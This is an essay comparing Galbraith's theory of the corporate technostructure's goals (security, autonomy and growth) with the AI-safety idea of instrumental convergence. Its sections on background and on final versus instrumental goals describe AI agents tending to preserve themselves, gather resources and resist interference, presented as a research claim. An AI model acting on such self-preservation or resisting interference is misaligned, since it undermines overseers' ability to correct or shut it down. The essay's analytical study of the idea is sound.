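# Galbraith's technostructure and instrumental convergence: survival, growth and autonomy in corporations and AI agents

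## Background: who controls a large corporation, and what an instrumental goal is

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith used the term "technostructure" for the people he thought ran a large corporation, meaning everyone who brings specialized knowledge to its group decisions, from senior officers to engineers and market analysts. He argued in 1967 that these people put the firm's security, their own freedom to decide and the firm's growth ahead of profit for shareholders. Since 2008, researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence have made a similar argument, that AI agents with very different goals will tend to protect themselves, gather resources and resist interference. They call this instrumental convergence.

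Galbraith's argument depends on two earlier developments in American business. Shareholders had lost much of their power to direct the largest companies, as Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means documented. A class of salaried managers had also appeared who could run those companies without shareholders' direction, and Alfred Chandler wrote their history.

### Owners who do not control

The owner of a corner shop decides what it sells. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Berle and the economist Means argued that shareholders of the largest American corporations no longer directed the companies they owned. Economists call this the separation of ownership and control.

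The statistics were Means's work, and he had already published them in a journal article, *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry* (Means, 1931). In it, he distinguished three things that the word "owner" usually combines. Means defined ownership as having an interest in an enterprise, that is, standing to benefit from it; control as having the major powers over it; and management as operating it. For example, a child who inherits a business owns it while a guardian controls it. For a corporation, Means located control with whoever has the real power to choose the board of directors.

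According to Means, managers who own hardly any stock can choose the board through the proxy, a form by which a shareholder hands over the right to vote. A small shareholder can skip the annual election, attend and cast a vote too small to matter, or sign the proxy that the company sends out. The proxy gives the vote to a committee that the existing management appoints, and the committee elects the directors. Managers can therefore pick their own successors as long as no shareholder is big enough to organize the others. At the end of 1929, the largest shareholder in the Pennsylvania Railroad held about a third of one percent of the stock, and the twenty largest together held 2.7 percent. None of those twenty was a director or officer. The closest parallel Means could find was the Catholic Church, where the Pope selects the cardinals and the cardinals select the next Pope.

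He then sorted the 200 largest American corporations outside banking and insurance by who controlled them at the end of 1929. These 42 railroads, 52 public utilities and 106 industrial companies held nearly half of all non-financial corporate assets.

| Who held ultimate control, according to Means | Share of the 200 companies | Share of their assets |
|---|---|---|
| The management, with no shareholder large enough to dominate | 44% | 58% |
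| A group using a legal device, such as a chain of holding companies | 21% | 22% |
| A shareholder or small group with a large minority stake | 23% | 14% |
| Owners of a majority of the stock | 5% | 2% |
| Owners of all or nearly all the stock | 6% | 4% |
| A receiver, who runs an insolvent company for its creditors | 1% | negligible |

Means added the top two rows together and concluded that 65 percent of the companies, with 80 percent of the assets, were controlled by people who owned little of them. That total is too high for Galbraith's purposes, because only the top row describes companies controlled by their own managers. The most common legal device at the largest companies was the pyramid, in which an investor buys just over half of a company that owns just over half of another company, and so on down. With less than $20 million, the Van Sweringen brothers controlled eight major railroads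 whose assets exceeded $2 billion. They had control without much ownership, but they were financiers rather than the railroads' own managers.

The figures in the top row are also less certain than they look. Means had reasonably definite information for nearly two-thirds of the companies. For others he relied on newspaper reports, and for some on what he called general "street knowledge". He set the line between minority control and management control at a stake of roughly 20 percent. He also traced control upward, so a railroad controlled by a second railroad counted as management-controlled if managers ran the second one. His data were worst for industrial companies, where ownership and control had separated least. Managers or legal devices controlled 54 percent of these companies, compared with 74 percent of the utilities. Galbraith's favorite examples, including General Motors and General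 Electric, are industrial companies. So the 1929 figures show a change that was under way in the part of the economy he cared about and much further along elsewhere.

Managers could still lose to a large shareholder. In 1929 John D. Rockefeller Jr., who owned 14.5 percent of the voting stock of Standard Oil of Indiana, fell out with its chairman, Colonel Stewart. Stewart had the board's support and refused to let Rockefeller use the company's proxy machinery. Rockefeller wrote to the shareholders himself, at considerable expense, and won with 59 percent of all votes. Means thought this case lay roughly at the boundary of management control, and he doubted whether a man with less money and prestige could have won with the same stake.

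Galbraith could take from this work the point that owning a large corporation and running it had become separate. Means did not show in the article that managers used their power for their own purposes, and he placed power no lower than the top of the company. He granted that everyone from the president to the office boy has some control over an enterprise, but he reserved the word "control" for the major powers, which in practice meant the power to choose directors.

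### Where the salaried managers came from

Chandler, a business historian, studied how companies came to need so many managers. According to American Heritage's *Master Business Historians*, he found that as late as 1840 the United States had no middle managers, meaning managers who supervise other managers and answer to someone above them. A merchant or mill owner could oversee the whole business in person.

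The railroads ended that, because a railroad had to keep trains, crews, freight and money moving on schedule across distances that no owner could watch over. Builders completed more than 6,000 miles of track in the 1840s. The economic historian David Landes, in *Alfred Chandler*, notes that Chandler gave some of the credit for the new management methods to men from the military academies, since armies had already faced problems on that scale.

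Chandler's *Strategy and Structure* (1962) presents case studies of Du Pont, General Motors, Standard Oil of New Jersey and Sears, Roebuck. At General Motors, William C. Durant had pulled together Buick, Oldsmobile, Cadillac, Chevrolet and other makers without building much of an organization to manage them, and he ran out of money. J.P. Morgan and Company and Pierre du Pont took over and, with the manager Alfred Sloan, built what business historians call a multidivisional firm. Each division in such a firm handles its own line of products, with its own factories and sales staff, while a head office divides the capital among them and judges their results. According to London Business School's *Strategy and Structure Redux*, Chandler thought the main advantage of this structure was that it freed top executives from routine work so they could attend to the fate of the whole enterprise. Market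 pressure led companies to reorganize, as their product lines multiplied until a single set of departments could no longer handle them all. By 1960, according to American Heritage, the multidivisional structure had become the accepted form.

A corporation can have a large, skilled managerial staff and still be controlled by an owner. General Motors developed its model hierarchy under a dominant shareholder, the Du Pont company, which came to own a controlling share. Chandler's history explains why large firms needed managers. Determining whether those managers also became independent of the owners requires evidence like Means's.

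*The Visible Hand* appeared in 1977, ten years after Galbraith's book, so it can support his thesis but cannot have been a source for it. The title plays on Adam Smith's invisible hand, the image for how market prices coordinate an economy without anyone in charge. In Chandler's account, managers took over part of that coordination. When a firm makes its own components, assembles them and sells through its own offices, its managers schedule the flow between stages, where separate firms would once have bargained with each other. Managers replaced markets where their coordination gave higher productivity, lower costs and higher profits, which it began to do once the volume of business grew large enough. Small firms survived in industries where customers did not want goods in mass quantities.

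Two of the propositions that Landes lists from Chandler's book are very close to Galbraith's views. One is that a managerial hierarchy, once it works, becomes its own source of permanence, power and continued growth. The other is that professional managers prefer long-term stability and growth to short-term gains. But Chandler thought producers had much less power over customers than Galbraith did. Galbraith thought that large producers manage the demand for their own goods, mainly through advertising, while Chandler wrote that the market remained the primary force in generating goods and services, and that managers based their decisions on estimates of demand.

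Some economists think that even Chandler credited managers with too much power. Mathews, in *The Visible Hand? The Economics of Alfred Chandler*, accepts that managers make the decisions but argues that the market still constrains the firm. It has to sell its products, hire its managers and attract outside capital, and customers and investors withdraw their money when managers make bad decisions. The need for outside capital is a problem for any theory in which managers are free to follow their own aims. Galbraith's reply was that the largest firms finance their growth from their own earnings and so seldom need outside capital.

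### Galbraith's book

Galbraith (1908–2006) taught economics at Harvard, had run wartime price control in Washington and was already famous for *The Affluent Society*. He had written most of *The New Industrial State* when President Kennedy sent him to India as ambassador, and he left the manuscript in a bank safety deposit box until he came back. Houghton Mifflin published the book in 1967. Revised editions carry copyright dates of 1971, 1978 and 1985, and Princeton University Press reissued the last of these in 2007 with a foreword by his son, the economist James K. Galbraith. In his introduction to the 1985 edition, Galbraith (1967) listed developments he had failed to foresee, including the wave of corporate takeovers, Japanese competition, and the tendency of an aging technostructure to fill up with people like those already in it.

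Galbraith called the world of the large corporations the "industrial system" in the 1967 edition of *The New Industrial State* and the "planning system" in later editions. His *Economics and the Public Purpose* (1973) divided the economy into a "planning system" and a "market system", a division that The New York Review of Books treated at the time as new to his thinking. The planning system consists of a few hundred firms, at most a thousand or two, that combine advanced technology with heavy investment and plan years ahead. Farms, repair shops and most small retailers lie outside it. According to Galbraith, the 200 largest manufacturers in 1974, a tenth of one percent of all manufacturing firms, held two-thirds of the assets used in manufacturing.

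Galbraith credited Berle and Means, but he added an explanation of why power had moved and a different account of where it had gone. In any period, he argued, power over production belongs to whoever supplies the ingredient that is hardest to obtain or replace. For centuries that was land, because a landowner could easily find laborers and the little capital that farming needed, while someone with capital could not so easily get land. Industry then made capital the scarce ingredient, and power passed to the capitalist. By the middle of the twentieth century, large firms were generating plenty of capital from their own earnings, but they could not generate specialized talent. They needed that talent inside a working organization, which is slow and costly to build and hard to rebuild once lost, so power had moved to the organization.

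Galbraith wanted a new word because "management" usually means only the chairman, the president and the main department heads. The technostructure is a far larger group, which excludes only the office and factory workers whose job is to follow instructions or routine. He calls a corporation "mature" when power has passed from its owners or founder to this group.

Two reviewers in The New York Review of Books criticized the idea, and both questioned whether ownership and control are separate. In June 1967, the economist Robert Heilbroner wrote that Galbraith had treated a trend as an accomplished fact. He argued that specialists may propose, but a small group at the top still decides, and that this group often turns out to represent large shareholders. The 1973 reviewer went further, arguing that top executives are, with few exceptions, rich men who own a great deal of stock, so one should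 expect them to run their companies for profit, exactly as an owner would.

The second attack raises a question about motives that Means's percentages cannot settle. An executive may own a tenth of one percent of a huge company, far too little to control it by votes, and still have most of his fortune in its shares. Means measured only the fraction of the company owned, which matters for who holds power, and not how much the stake matters to the executive, which affects how he will use that power. Galbraith's claim about motives therefore needs separate evidence, which neither Means's table nor Chandler's account of the multidivisional firm provides.

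### Final goals and instrumental goals

Philosophers and AI researchers distinguish final goals, which an agent wants for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it wants because they help to achieve another goal.

Suppose one woman wants to sail around the world and her neighbor wants to restore an old church organ. Their final goals are unrelated, but both save money, look after their health and turn down a job that would take up their weekends. They share money, health and free time as instrumental goals because these are useful for almost anything a person might want to do. If somebody gave the sailor a boat and a year's supplies, she could stop saving without losing anything she cares about. A miser would keep saving, because money is a miser's final goal. Someone who saw only their bank statements might not be able to tell the sailor from the miser for years.

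Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals, including artificial agents, will share certain instrumental goals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources, because these help with nearly any final goal. On this account, an agent can seek to stay in operation even if nobody designed it to value its own survival.

The technostructure's pursuit of security looks like self-preservation, its pursuit of growth like gaining resources, and its pursuit of autonomy like freedom from interference. But the example of the sailor and the miser shows why goals shouldn't be matched by outward appearance alone, and writers on corporations disagree about which of the two a growing firm resembles. Galbraith held in his 1985 introduction that people want power for its own sake and that executives cherish it, which would make a larger firm something close to a final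 goal for those who run it. Heilbroner pointed out in a footnote that security, autonomy and growth are all compatible with maximizing profit over a long enough period. On that reading, they are instrumental goals, and the final goal is to maximize profit, as in economics textbooks.

A corporation's staff have salaries, careers and reputations that depend on the firm, so they can want it to survive and grow whatever it makes. The argument about AI agents doesn't assume any such people inside the agent. It derives the agent's other goals from what would help to achieve a single final goal. This raises the question of whether the two lists of goals match only in name or also arise in the same way.

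## Ford from 1903 to the Mustang: how decisions passed to specialists

Galbraith traced the power of the technostructure to how modern companies make things. In the second chapter of *The New Industrial State*, he compared the first car the Ford Motor Company sold, in 1903, with the Mustang, which it introduced in spring 1964.

### Two cars from one company

| | The first Ford, 1903 | The Mustang, 1964 |
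|---|---|---|
| Time | About four months from the founding of the company to the first car, after some months of preparation | Three and a half years of preparation, with the design fixed for roughly the last eighteen months |
| Money | $100,000 of stock, of which investors paid $28,000 in cash | $9 million for engineering and styling, $50 million for tooling |
| Ford's workforce | 125 | 317,000 |
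| Size of the company | Authorized capital of $150,000 | Assets of about $6 billion |

In 1977 Ford spent roughly $600 million to bring out two more models, the Zephyr and the Fairmont, though inflation accounts for part of the increase. Galbraith acknowledged that the 1903 figures understate what the first car required, because suppliers such as the Dodge Brothers had their own plant and machinery. But the difference between those figures and the later ones is far too large for this to matter.

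Galbraith defined technology as the systematic application of scientific or other organized knowledge to practical tasks. No branch of science covers a whole car, but metallurgists know about engine blocks and chemists know about paint. To use their knowledge, a company has to divide the job into pieces that each match what some specialist knows, then fit the pieces together. Galbraith derived the rest of his argument from this division of the work.

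Preparing to make a car took longer by the time of the Mustang. In 1903, Ford's men could fetch ordinary steel from a warehouse in the morning and shape it that afternoon. For the Mustang, designers or a laboratory had to specify the steel, a mill had to make it, and Ford had to obtain machines to work it and then test the result. Galbraith found the same change in navies. Philip II of Spain had no navy when he decided to invade England in 1587, but he could mostly use merchant ships, and 130 vessels sailed the next year. Galbraith thought a first-rate industrial power would need at least twenty years to build a modern fleet of that size.

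Work that takes longer ties up more capital and commits it to one product. The Dodge Brothers' machine shop, which made the first Ford's engine and chassis, could have worked equally well on bicycles or steam engines. Galbraith estimated that the shop could have adapted in a few hours if Ford had switched from gasoline to steam power. The Mustang's tools, by contrast, could make only the Mustang, and any appreciable change to the car would have meant redoing much of the work.

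Mistakes therefore became much more expensive. The first Fords had brakes and cooling systems that did not work, and a Los Angeles dealer complained that the front wheels turned the wrong way. Ford fixed these faults promptly and the car's reputation did not suffer. Similar faults in the Mustang would have been slow and expensive to fix. Ford had to predict years in advance what buyers would want and which materials and skills might run short, then act on those forecasts by arranging supplies and persuading customers to want the car. Galbraith called this combination "planning". For the riskiest products, such as advanced weapons, he expected companies to get the state to pay for development or guarantee a market.

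Galbraith's example, the Mustang, sold better than Ford had planned. Ford's Edsel, launched in 1957, sold so badly that the company dropped it two years later. In a footnote, Galbraith granted that plans can be imprecise and sometimes fail, but argued that the Edsel was famous because people expected such cars to succeed. A reviewer for FEE, an American free-market foundation, singled out the way Galbraith treated the Edsel as an exception. The reviewer had written about corporations for *Fortune* for six years, and came to think he had been naive to believe that big firms could dictate to their customers.

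The Edsel's failure only slightly weakens the argument about specialists, because a company that can lose tens of millions of dollars on a bad guess has good reason to employ people who guess well, no matter how often they fail. The failure is a bigger problem for Galbraith's belief that planning makes large companies secure.

### Why a superior cannot easily overrule a group

Planning and engineering both take more knowledge than one person has. Galbraith allowed in his sixth chapter that a moderate genius might learn enough metallurgy, chemistry, procurement, labor relations, styling and selling to develop a car alone. But a company cannot count on finding such a person. It can much more reliably train ordinary people, each deeply in a narrow field, and combine what they know.

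Committees do most of the combining of specialists' information. Members question one another's information on the spot, and over time they learn whose figures to trust. Galbraith thought a hierarchy of committees was a reasonable way to picture a business. His claims are about committees whose members pool information, so that everyone leaves knowing more. He excluded committees whose members represent rival interests, because there one side wins what another loses.

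If one engineer decides which steel to use for an axle, his superior can go through his reasoning and reverse the decision. But if the decision depends on what a metallurgist, a cost accountant and a buyer each know, the superior cannot check it alone. He has to ask other specialists, who then make the decision.

Galbraith had been such a superior himself when he ran American price control early in the Second World War. Decisions reached him after lawyers, economists, accountants and people who knew the industry had worked through them. He would have needed hours or days of investigation to change one responsibly, and in that time his staff would have made a dozen more. With enough assistants he could have checked them all, but they would largely have duplicated the staff they were checking.

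Galbraith's best-known illustration is the laboratory at Los Alamos, where the United States developed the atomic bomb. The physicist Enrico Fermi rode a bicycle to work there, while General Leslie Groves presided over the project. According to Galbraith, Fermi and a few colleagues could have ended the project in its early stages, whereas Groves could have been replaced at any moment without loss. The example shows that specialists can stop a project, but not that they choose which projects to start. Fermi could not have committed the country to building a bomb.

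Galbraith illustrated this with an imaginary General Electric toaster that etches a message or a monogram on the toast. The company's president might think of it, but proposing new products is the job of the product-development staff. Engineers and stylists then report on whether the toaster can work and what it would cost, and market researchers on whether it would sell and at what price. Galbraith held that no executive would approve the toaster without these reports or against an unfavorable one. He thought an executive would be almost as unlikely to reject it after a favorable one, because people remember who turned down a good product. On this account, the president only ratifies what the staff have already decided.

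A superior who steps in anyway can make the decision worse. He brings information that nobody has tested, and his subordinates may be unable to discount it because he is the boss. Galbraith concluded that the group needs protection from interference, whether by its own president or by shareholders and officials who know even less. This need gives the technostructure its interest in autonomy. At this point in the argument, autonomy is an instrumental goal because specialists need it to decide well, whether or not they also enjoy it.

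By 1985, Galbraith had become less confident that specialists decide well. In his introduction that year, he admitted that he had pictured the technostructure as highly competent, even though he had met many dull executives at Ford and other companies during the war.

### Who counts as a member

Galbraith avoided the word "management" because it leaves out most of the people whose information goes into a decision. Membership of the technostructure depends on what a person contributes, not on rank. A market researcher whose report leads the company to drop a toaster is a member even if she supervises nobody, while a typist who only copies out the report is not.

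Owning shares does not make anyone a member of the technostructure either. Galbraith noted that descendants of the Du Pont and Ford founders had long been active in the family companies, but he said they earned their influence by working inside it. He also gave little weight to the board of directors. He described directors as receiving thick files with recommendations attached, discussing them briefly and leaving in the belief that they had made a decision.

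Galbraith treated power as the ability to determine the content of decisions, whereas for Means it was the ability to choose the directors. Both can be right about the same company, because a group of engineers and market researchers may determine the design of a car while one large shareholder can dismiss the president.

### Henry Ford against his own specialists

Galbraith also used the Ford company as an example of one man trying to keep the decisions for himself. By his account, Henry Ford resisted the specialists, and the company performed so badly in the Second World War that people in Washington discussed seizing it or having Studebaker, a much smaller carmaker, manage it.

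American Heritage's *Citizen Ford* describes how Henry Ford overruled his engineers and managers. In 1912 his engineers surprised him with an improved Model T that was longer, lower and smoother to ride in. He tore off its doors, smashed the windshield and bashed in the roof. He made a show of countermanding William Knudsen, widely considered the ablest man in the company, until Knudsen left in 1921. Later his son Edsel and the chief engineer spent about six months working on a six-cylinder engine. Ford invited the engineer to see a new scrap conveyor, which carried the engine as its first load.

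Knudsen went to General Motors, which put him in charge of Chevrolet. In 1926 Ford's sales fell from 1.87 million to 1.67 million while Chevrolet's rose from 280,000 to 400,000. Ford gave up the Model T the next year and had to close his factories to retool for its successor, which fits Galbraith's point about equipment that can make only one product. By early 1946 the company was losing an estimated $10 million a month. Arjay Miller, who later became president of Ford, joined that year and found bookkeepers estimating how many million dollars each foot of a stack of invoices represented.

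Galbraith doubted that Ford had replaced group decisions even then. He thought Ford had only pushed them down to more and more obscure people, which made the decisions worse. Ford denied that the government had any right to fix prices, so during the war his executives came to Washington to discuss prices with Galbraith's office without Ford's knowledge.

Ford's earlier success is harder for Galbraith to explain. In 1913, the year after Henry Ford wrecked his engineers' car, his company made 260,720 cars with 13,000 workers. The other 299 American carmakers together made 286,770 cars with about five times as many workers. Ford's company was installing the first moving assembly lines, so it already had divided work, specialized machinery and a large organization. It netted more than $100 million as late as 1922, according to American Heritage. For at least a decade, then, Ford could overrule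 his specialists and still make a fortune. The damage came when he refused to improve his cars to keep up with his rivals.

The end of Ford's rule also fits poorly with Galbraith's account. Galbraith wrote that Ford was defeated "despite his complete ownership of the company" and that Ernest Breech rebuilt the technostructure on Ford's death. In American Heritage's account, Ford gave way to another owner while he was still alive. Edsel had died in 1943, and his widow, Eleanor Clay Ford, threatened to sell her stock unless Ford made way for her son, Henry Ford II. Henry Ford II then brought in professional managers and gave them nearly unlimited power, so the specialists got their authority from the family that owned the company.

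Galbraith's other main example ended similarly. Sewell Avery, who ran the retailer Montgomery Ward while owning only a minority of its stock, dismissed some fifty senior officers and let the company fall far behind Sears, Roebuck, once its equal. The stockholders eventually joined together to remove him. Galbraith took the two cases to show that power must pass to the technostructure. They also show that shareholders could still remove a company's head when his own executives could not.

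Both men were old and eccentric by the end, and Ford came to believe that newspapers had invented the Second World War. A critic could say that senility, rather than one-man rule, ruined the company. Galbraith granted that the two were singularly unqualified, but answered that men of better judgment would not have tried to rule alone. That answer makes his claim very hard to refute, because both an autocrat who fails and a sensible executive who shares power confirm it. A large, technically complex company that did well for a long time under one dominant person would count against it.

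### Chief executives and founders

An ordinary chief executive can have a good deal of power without overruling any specialist. Galbraith conceded that leaders choose who sits in the deciding groups, which he called perhaps their most important function, and that they can usefully break an organization's routine. This concession is larger than he made it sound, because a president can influence whether the toaster gets made by giving the job to people who like new products or leaving it with people who dislike risk.

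Leaders also divide up the capital, which was a main task of the head offices that Chandler described. The toaster's engineers and market researchers can report that it will work and sell, but that doesn't settle whether the money would be better spent in the division that makes generators. Galbraith would have said that specialists prepare this comparison too, since he thought genuine policy questions were the ones that most needed the group's information. He was probably right about who prepares the figures. But when several projects look reasonable on those figures, the person who picks one is making a real decision. Galbraith's main example of executives deferring to their staff involves a hypothetical product, and he offered no count of how often executives reject or change what their staff recommend.

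Galbraith did propose one test that outsiders can apply. If a single person really ran General Motors or IBM, he argued, the share price would move with news of that person's health. Investors ignored such news, so he concluded that they understood power lay with the organization. He allowed that shares in smaller or newer companies dominated by one man do respond to it. By this test, a giant company whose shares fell when its founder became ill would still be an "entrepreneurial corporation", his term for one in which an individual who controls the capital keeps the power. He associated such companies with youth, small size and simple operations.

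The technology companies that grew up after John Kenneth Galbraith wrote were neither small nor simple, and some had very prominent founders. James K. Galbraith addressed this objection in his foreword to the 2007 edition, where he said critics had in mind Bill Gates of Microsoft and Steve Jobs of Apple. He replied that Microsoft needed to look "cool" and that the image of the young genius served the organization. In his view, the company's success rested first on its exclusive deal to supply the operating system for IBM's early personal computers, then on patents, and later partly on disputed uses of market power. He described Gates as its chief businessman, never its scientific leader, and said that large, awkward committees made the products.

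He thought Robert Noyce, who invented the integrated circuit and then founded Intel, was a better example of a scientist-entrepreneur. But he added that Intel's technical lead had come to depend on large teams of scientists. He said nothing about how Jobs ran Apple.

In 2017 he reworked the foreword for The Nation as *This 50 Year-Old Economics Book Helps Explain the Corporate Republic We Live In*. He added that computing specialists had broken away from the big industrial firms because chips and software were worth more when they were not tied to one manufacturer's machines. The new companies could also avoid the debts and pensions the old ones had built up. He described the resulting technostructure as less stable than in the 1960s, with a bigger role for investment bankers and financial raiders.

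His reply is convincing about who designs the products, since Gates could not have written all of Microsoft's software, just as Henry Ford could not have machined all of his company's parts. It is less convincing about who directs the company. A chief businessman who negotiates the contract on which everything else depends has made one of the company's most important decisions, even if committees write every line of the code. The foreword treats Gates's wealth as useful publicity for Microsoft, but a founder with a large block of shares can also use it to keep his position.

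Technical complexity gives specialists a large say in what a company makes, but a determined owner can still overrule them. They are free of such an owner only if the shares are also spread among many holders, as they were at the Pennsylvania Railroad in 1929 but not at Ford under Henry Ford. Galbraith's account of what the technostructure wants is about companies that are both technically complex and widely held.

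## The corporation of 1967: security and autonomy first, then growth

Economists held that large corporations try to make as much profit as they can. Galbraith thought this described a Wisconsin dairy farm better than General Motors. A farm has no influence on the price of milk, and its competitors make all the money they can, so it has to do the same or go under. A company that sets its own prices can pursue other goals.

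In his fifteenth chapter, Galbraith ranked what he thought were the technostructure's goals. The first was security, meaning enough earnings to keep outsiders from interfering. The second was the fastest possible growth in sales. Technical achievement and a rising dividend came after that, and all other goals came last.

### Profits for strangers

Galbraith argues against the older view, that corporations maximize profit, on the ground that the people who make the decisions in a mature corporation do not get the profits. Engineers, buyers and sales executives draw salaries that hardly vary with the year's earnings. They know early about new products and price changes, but they are not allowed to use that knowledge to make money for themselves, and the colleagues who share their decisions would probably notice if they did. Anyone who believes in profit maximization must therefore suppose that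 people who give up their own chances of profit work to produce the largest possible profit for shareholders they have never met.

In the 1930s Berle feared that managers free of shareholder control would plunder the company. Galbraith replied that this had rarely happened, partly because new securities laws made insiders disclose their pay and dealings, and partly because members of a group watch one another. He treated Chrysler as an exception because some of its senior officers had made money in the early 1960s from businesses that sold to the company.

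This argument gives a reason to doubt that the technostructure maximizes shareholders' profit, but it doesn't establish what the technostructure wants instead. It is also weaker for top executives than for engineers. Galbraith cited a 1939 study of 176 large corporations, in which officers and directors together held a median of 2.1 percent of their company's stock. Like Means's percentages, that figure doesn't show how much the shares mattered to the people who held them.

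### From survival to an earnings floor

Galbraith began his ranking by assuming that an organization, like an organism, puts its own survival first. He gave no argument for this beyond its plausibility. He then applied it to the technostructure, which is not quite the same as the company. A company may survive a takeover and go on making the same toasters with the same workers, while the engineers and market researchers in its technostructure lose their power to decide and take orders from a new head office.

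Specialists keep that power only as long as outsiders leave them alone, so the technostructure needs autonomy to survive. Autonomy in turn depends on earnings. Shareholders stay quiet while the company pays its usual dividend, and lenders and buyers of new shares have no say while it can pay for new plant from its own earnings. If earnings cannot cover both, the people who supply the missing capital can ask questions and impose conditions. Poor results also attract management consultants, who examine the pay and performance of the technostructure itself. Galbraith observed that fights for control of large corporations happened almost entirely at companies with losses or meager and irregular earnings.

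The earnings floor is the lowest profit that keeps all these people from interfering. If profit falls below it, the technostructure can lose everything it cares about. Profit above the floor goes to somebody else and adds little to the technostructure's independence.

Suppose a company must earn at least $40 million a year for its staff to keep their independence. One plan will earn $60 million for certain. Another is equally likely to earn $150 million or lose $10 million, an average of $70 million. A shareholder with stock in fifty companies would prefer the gamble, because good and bad luck will roughly cancel out across them. The staff would choose the certain $60 million, because they would get hardly any of the extra profit if the gamble succeeded and would lose their independence if it failed. Galbraith concluded that the technostructure puts avoiding losses ahead of maximizing profit.

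Galbraith had some evidence that executives' jobs were very safe. A 1955 study by Mabel Newcomer followed 308 chairmen and presidents of the largest corporations who were in office in 1925, four years before the Depression began. Of the 308, 265 stayed with the same firm until they died or retired. Only five lost their jobs because the company failed or fired them, while sixteen lost them because control of the company changed, although some of those sixteen had sold their own stake. Of 313 executives in office in 1900, only 157 had stayed until death or retirement. The 1925 figures fit Galbraith's picture of executives who had more to fear from a change of control than from ordinary failure. They don't show that the executives made cautious decisions to protect their jobs, since profitable companies with lenient boards would produce the same numbers.

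The wish for autonomy also explained why executives of very profitable companies complained so much about government, which puzzled Galbraith's contemporaries. An owner who ran his own company resisted regulation because it reduced his income, but in Galbraith's view the technostructure resisted it because an official who can overrule a decision is as disruptive as a shareholder who can.

Galbraith never explained how to find the profit floor for a particular company. He joked that almost everyone accepts a company's need for an adequate profit, and that adequate generally means whatever the company is making. This exposes a weakness in his theory, because any level of profit can count as enough unless someone can say in advance roughly where the floor is.

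### State-owned companies

If specialists need autonomy because of how they make decisions, they should need it whoever owns the company. A government that overrules its engineers should do the same kind of damage as Henry Ford did. In his ninth chapter, Galbraith tested this idea on three kinds of state-owned industry.

After the Second World War, Britain nationalized its coal, electricity, gas and transport. The government then had to decide whether members of Parliament could question ministers about what these industries did. A minister who had to answer for a decision would need to know of it beforehand and have a staff to judge it. Decisions would then move from the company to the ministry, which would cause long delays. Britain gave the industries autonomy instead, even on matters as large as whether to rely on atomic power. Socialists such as Aneurin Bevan, who wanted Parliament to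 have more control, found that public ownership had given it very little.

India and Ceylon took the other course. Their parliaments examined the budgets of public companies and questioned ministers on any of their actions. Politicians cared most about prices and wages, so they kept prices low and wages high, which left little or nothing to invest. For about twenty years after independence, nearly all of India's public enterprises ran at a loss. Galbraith named Air India and the Hindustan Machine Tool Company as exceptions, and both had a good deal of autonomy, as did the railroads.

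Two companies and a railroad system are a small sample. Galbraith himself said that Indian enterprises also had less experienced technical staff and rigid civil-service rules about hiring. And a government may leave a company alone because it already does well, in which case autonomy is the result of success. But Galbraith suggested that officials left the airlines alone because they flew on them and could sense the danger of meddling. If he was right, Air India's autonomy did not depend on its financial results, which makes the company slightly better evidence than it first appears.

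The Soviet company had fewer decisions to protect, because the state set its prices and targets and arranged its supplies. Its managers still told visitors that they needed autonomy, and critics accused the heads of large plants of behaving like feudal lords. The Communist Party kept a secretary in each plant to check its decisions. He could no longer check those he had joined in making, because he was responsible for them, but if he stayed out, nobody told him what was going on. Galbraith inferred that Soviet companies had large and increasing autonomy in practice, though he added that no one could be sure.

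Soviet managers used this freedom differently from Galbraith's American executives. In a footnote, Galbraith cited David Granick, an economist who studied Soviet management and found that managers misled their superiors to get lower targets and successfully resisted starting new products. They also demanded investment funds and began projects without enough money, expecting the state to supply the rest later. So they sought autonomy and resources, as Galbraith's theory would suggest, but avoided technical progress and often avoided higher output. How the system rewards a technostructure's members seems to affect its desire for growth much more than its desire for autonomy.

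### Why a safe company grows

In an American corporation, growth brought rewards. Once earnings were safely above the minimum, Galbraith thought the technostructure would aim for the greatest possible growth in sales.

His first reason was promotion. If a company doubles its engineering work, it needs more engineers and more people to supervise them, and those who planned the expansion are obvious candidates for the better-paid jobs. Growth therefore rewards the people who make the decisions, while extra profit goes to shareholders they don't know.

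His second reason was that growth protects against shrinking. When orders fell, an old-fashioned factory with a few managers and many manual workers could send the workers home and call them back later, while the managers kept their jobs. A mature corporation spends much more of its money on specialists, who work in groups. The cost accountant and the buyer may be unable to choose steel for an axle if the company dismisses the metallurgist. The people deciding on cuts would also be dismissing their own colleagues, or themselves. Galbraith thought this was why companies sometimes took on barely profitable work "to hold the organization together".

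Galbraith claimed that depressions troubled the old owner-run business less than the giant corporation. A reviewer of the second edition in The New York Review of Books dismissed this as nonsense. An owner certainly suffers in a depression, since the lost profits are his. The claim is easier to defend if it is about layoffs, because an owner can lay off staff and keep his own job. But that reading implies that corporations protect their office staff when business is bad, and they did not always do so. The economist Oliver Williamson observed that some companies with unstable demand varied their white-collar employment more than their blue-collar over the business cycle. Galbraith acknowledged in a later edition that many executives lost their jobs in the recession of 1974–75, though he presumed they were the less competent ones.

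Shleifer and Vishny's *Management entrenchment* later proposed another reason for chief executives to expand. In its model, a chief executive makes himself hard to replace by expanding the company in directions that suit his own talents. If he runs steel mills better than any likely successor and adds $1 million a year to each mill's profit, replacing him costs shareholders $3 million a year when the company has three mills and $10 million when it has ten. Shareholders will therefore put up with more from him as the company grows. Growth in this model is a means to job security for one person rather than for the whole technostructure.

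The next two goals on Galbraith's list were technical achievement and a rising dividend. New technology creates jobs for technologists, attracts customers and brings prestige, much as a discovery does in a university. But research is expensive and may fail, so a company has to drop a project that threatens the earnings floor or get the state to pay for it. A rising dividend pleases the public, who treat it as a sign of good management. At all but the very largest companies, it also discourages shareholders from selling to someone who wants to take over. Galbraith called this goal a concession to orthodox economics and insisted that managers would not pursue it by setting prices high enough to hurt growth.

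The corporation could devote any remaining money and attention to anything that did not endanger security or growth, such as better schools, heart disease research or campaigns to explain free enterprise.

### Baumol and Marris put the idea into equations

Galbraith took the combination of a minimum profit and maximum sales partly from the economists William Baumol and Robin Marris, who had worked it out mathematically. In *The correspondence between Baumol and Galbraith (1957–1958)*, Chirat (2020) uses letters from Galbraith's papers to show that Galbraith had also helped to provoke Baumol's version.

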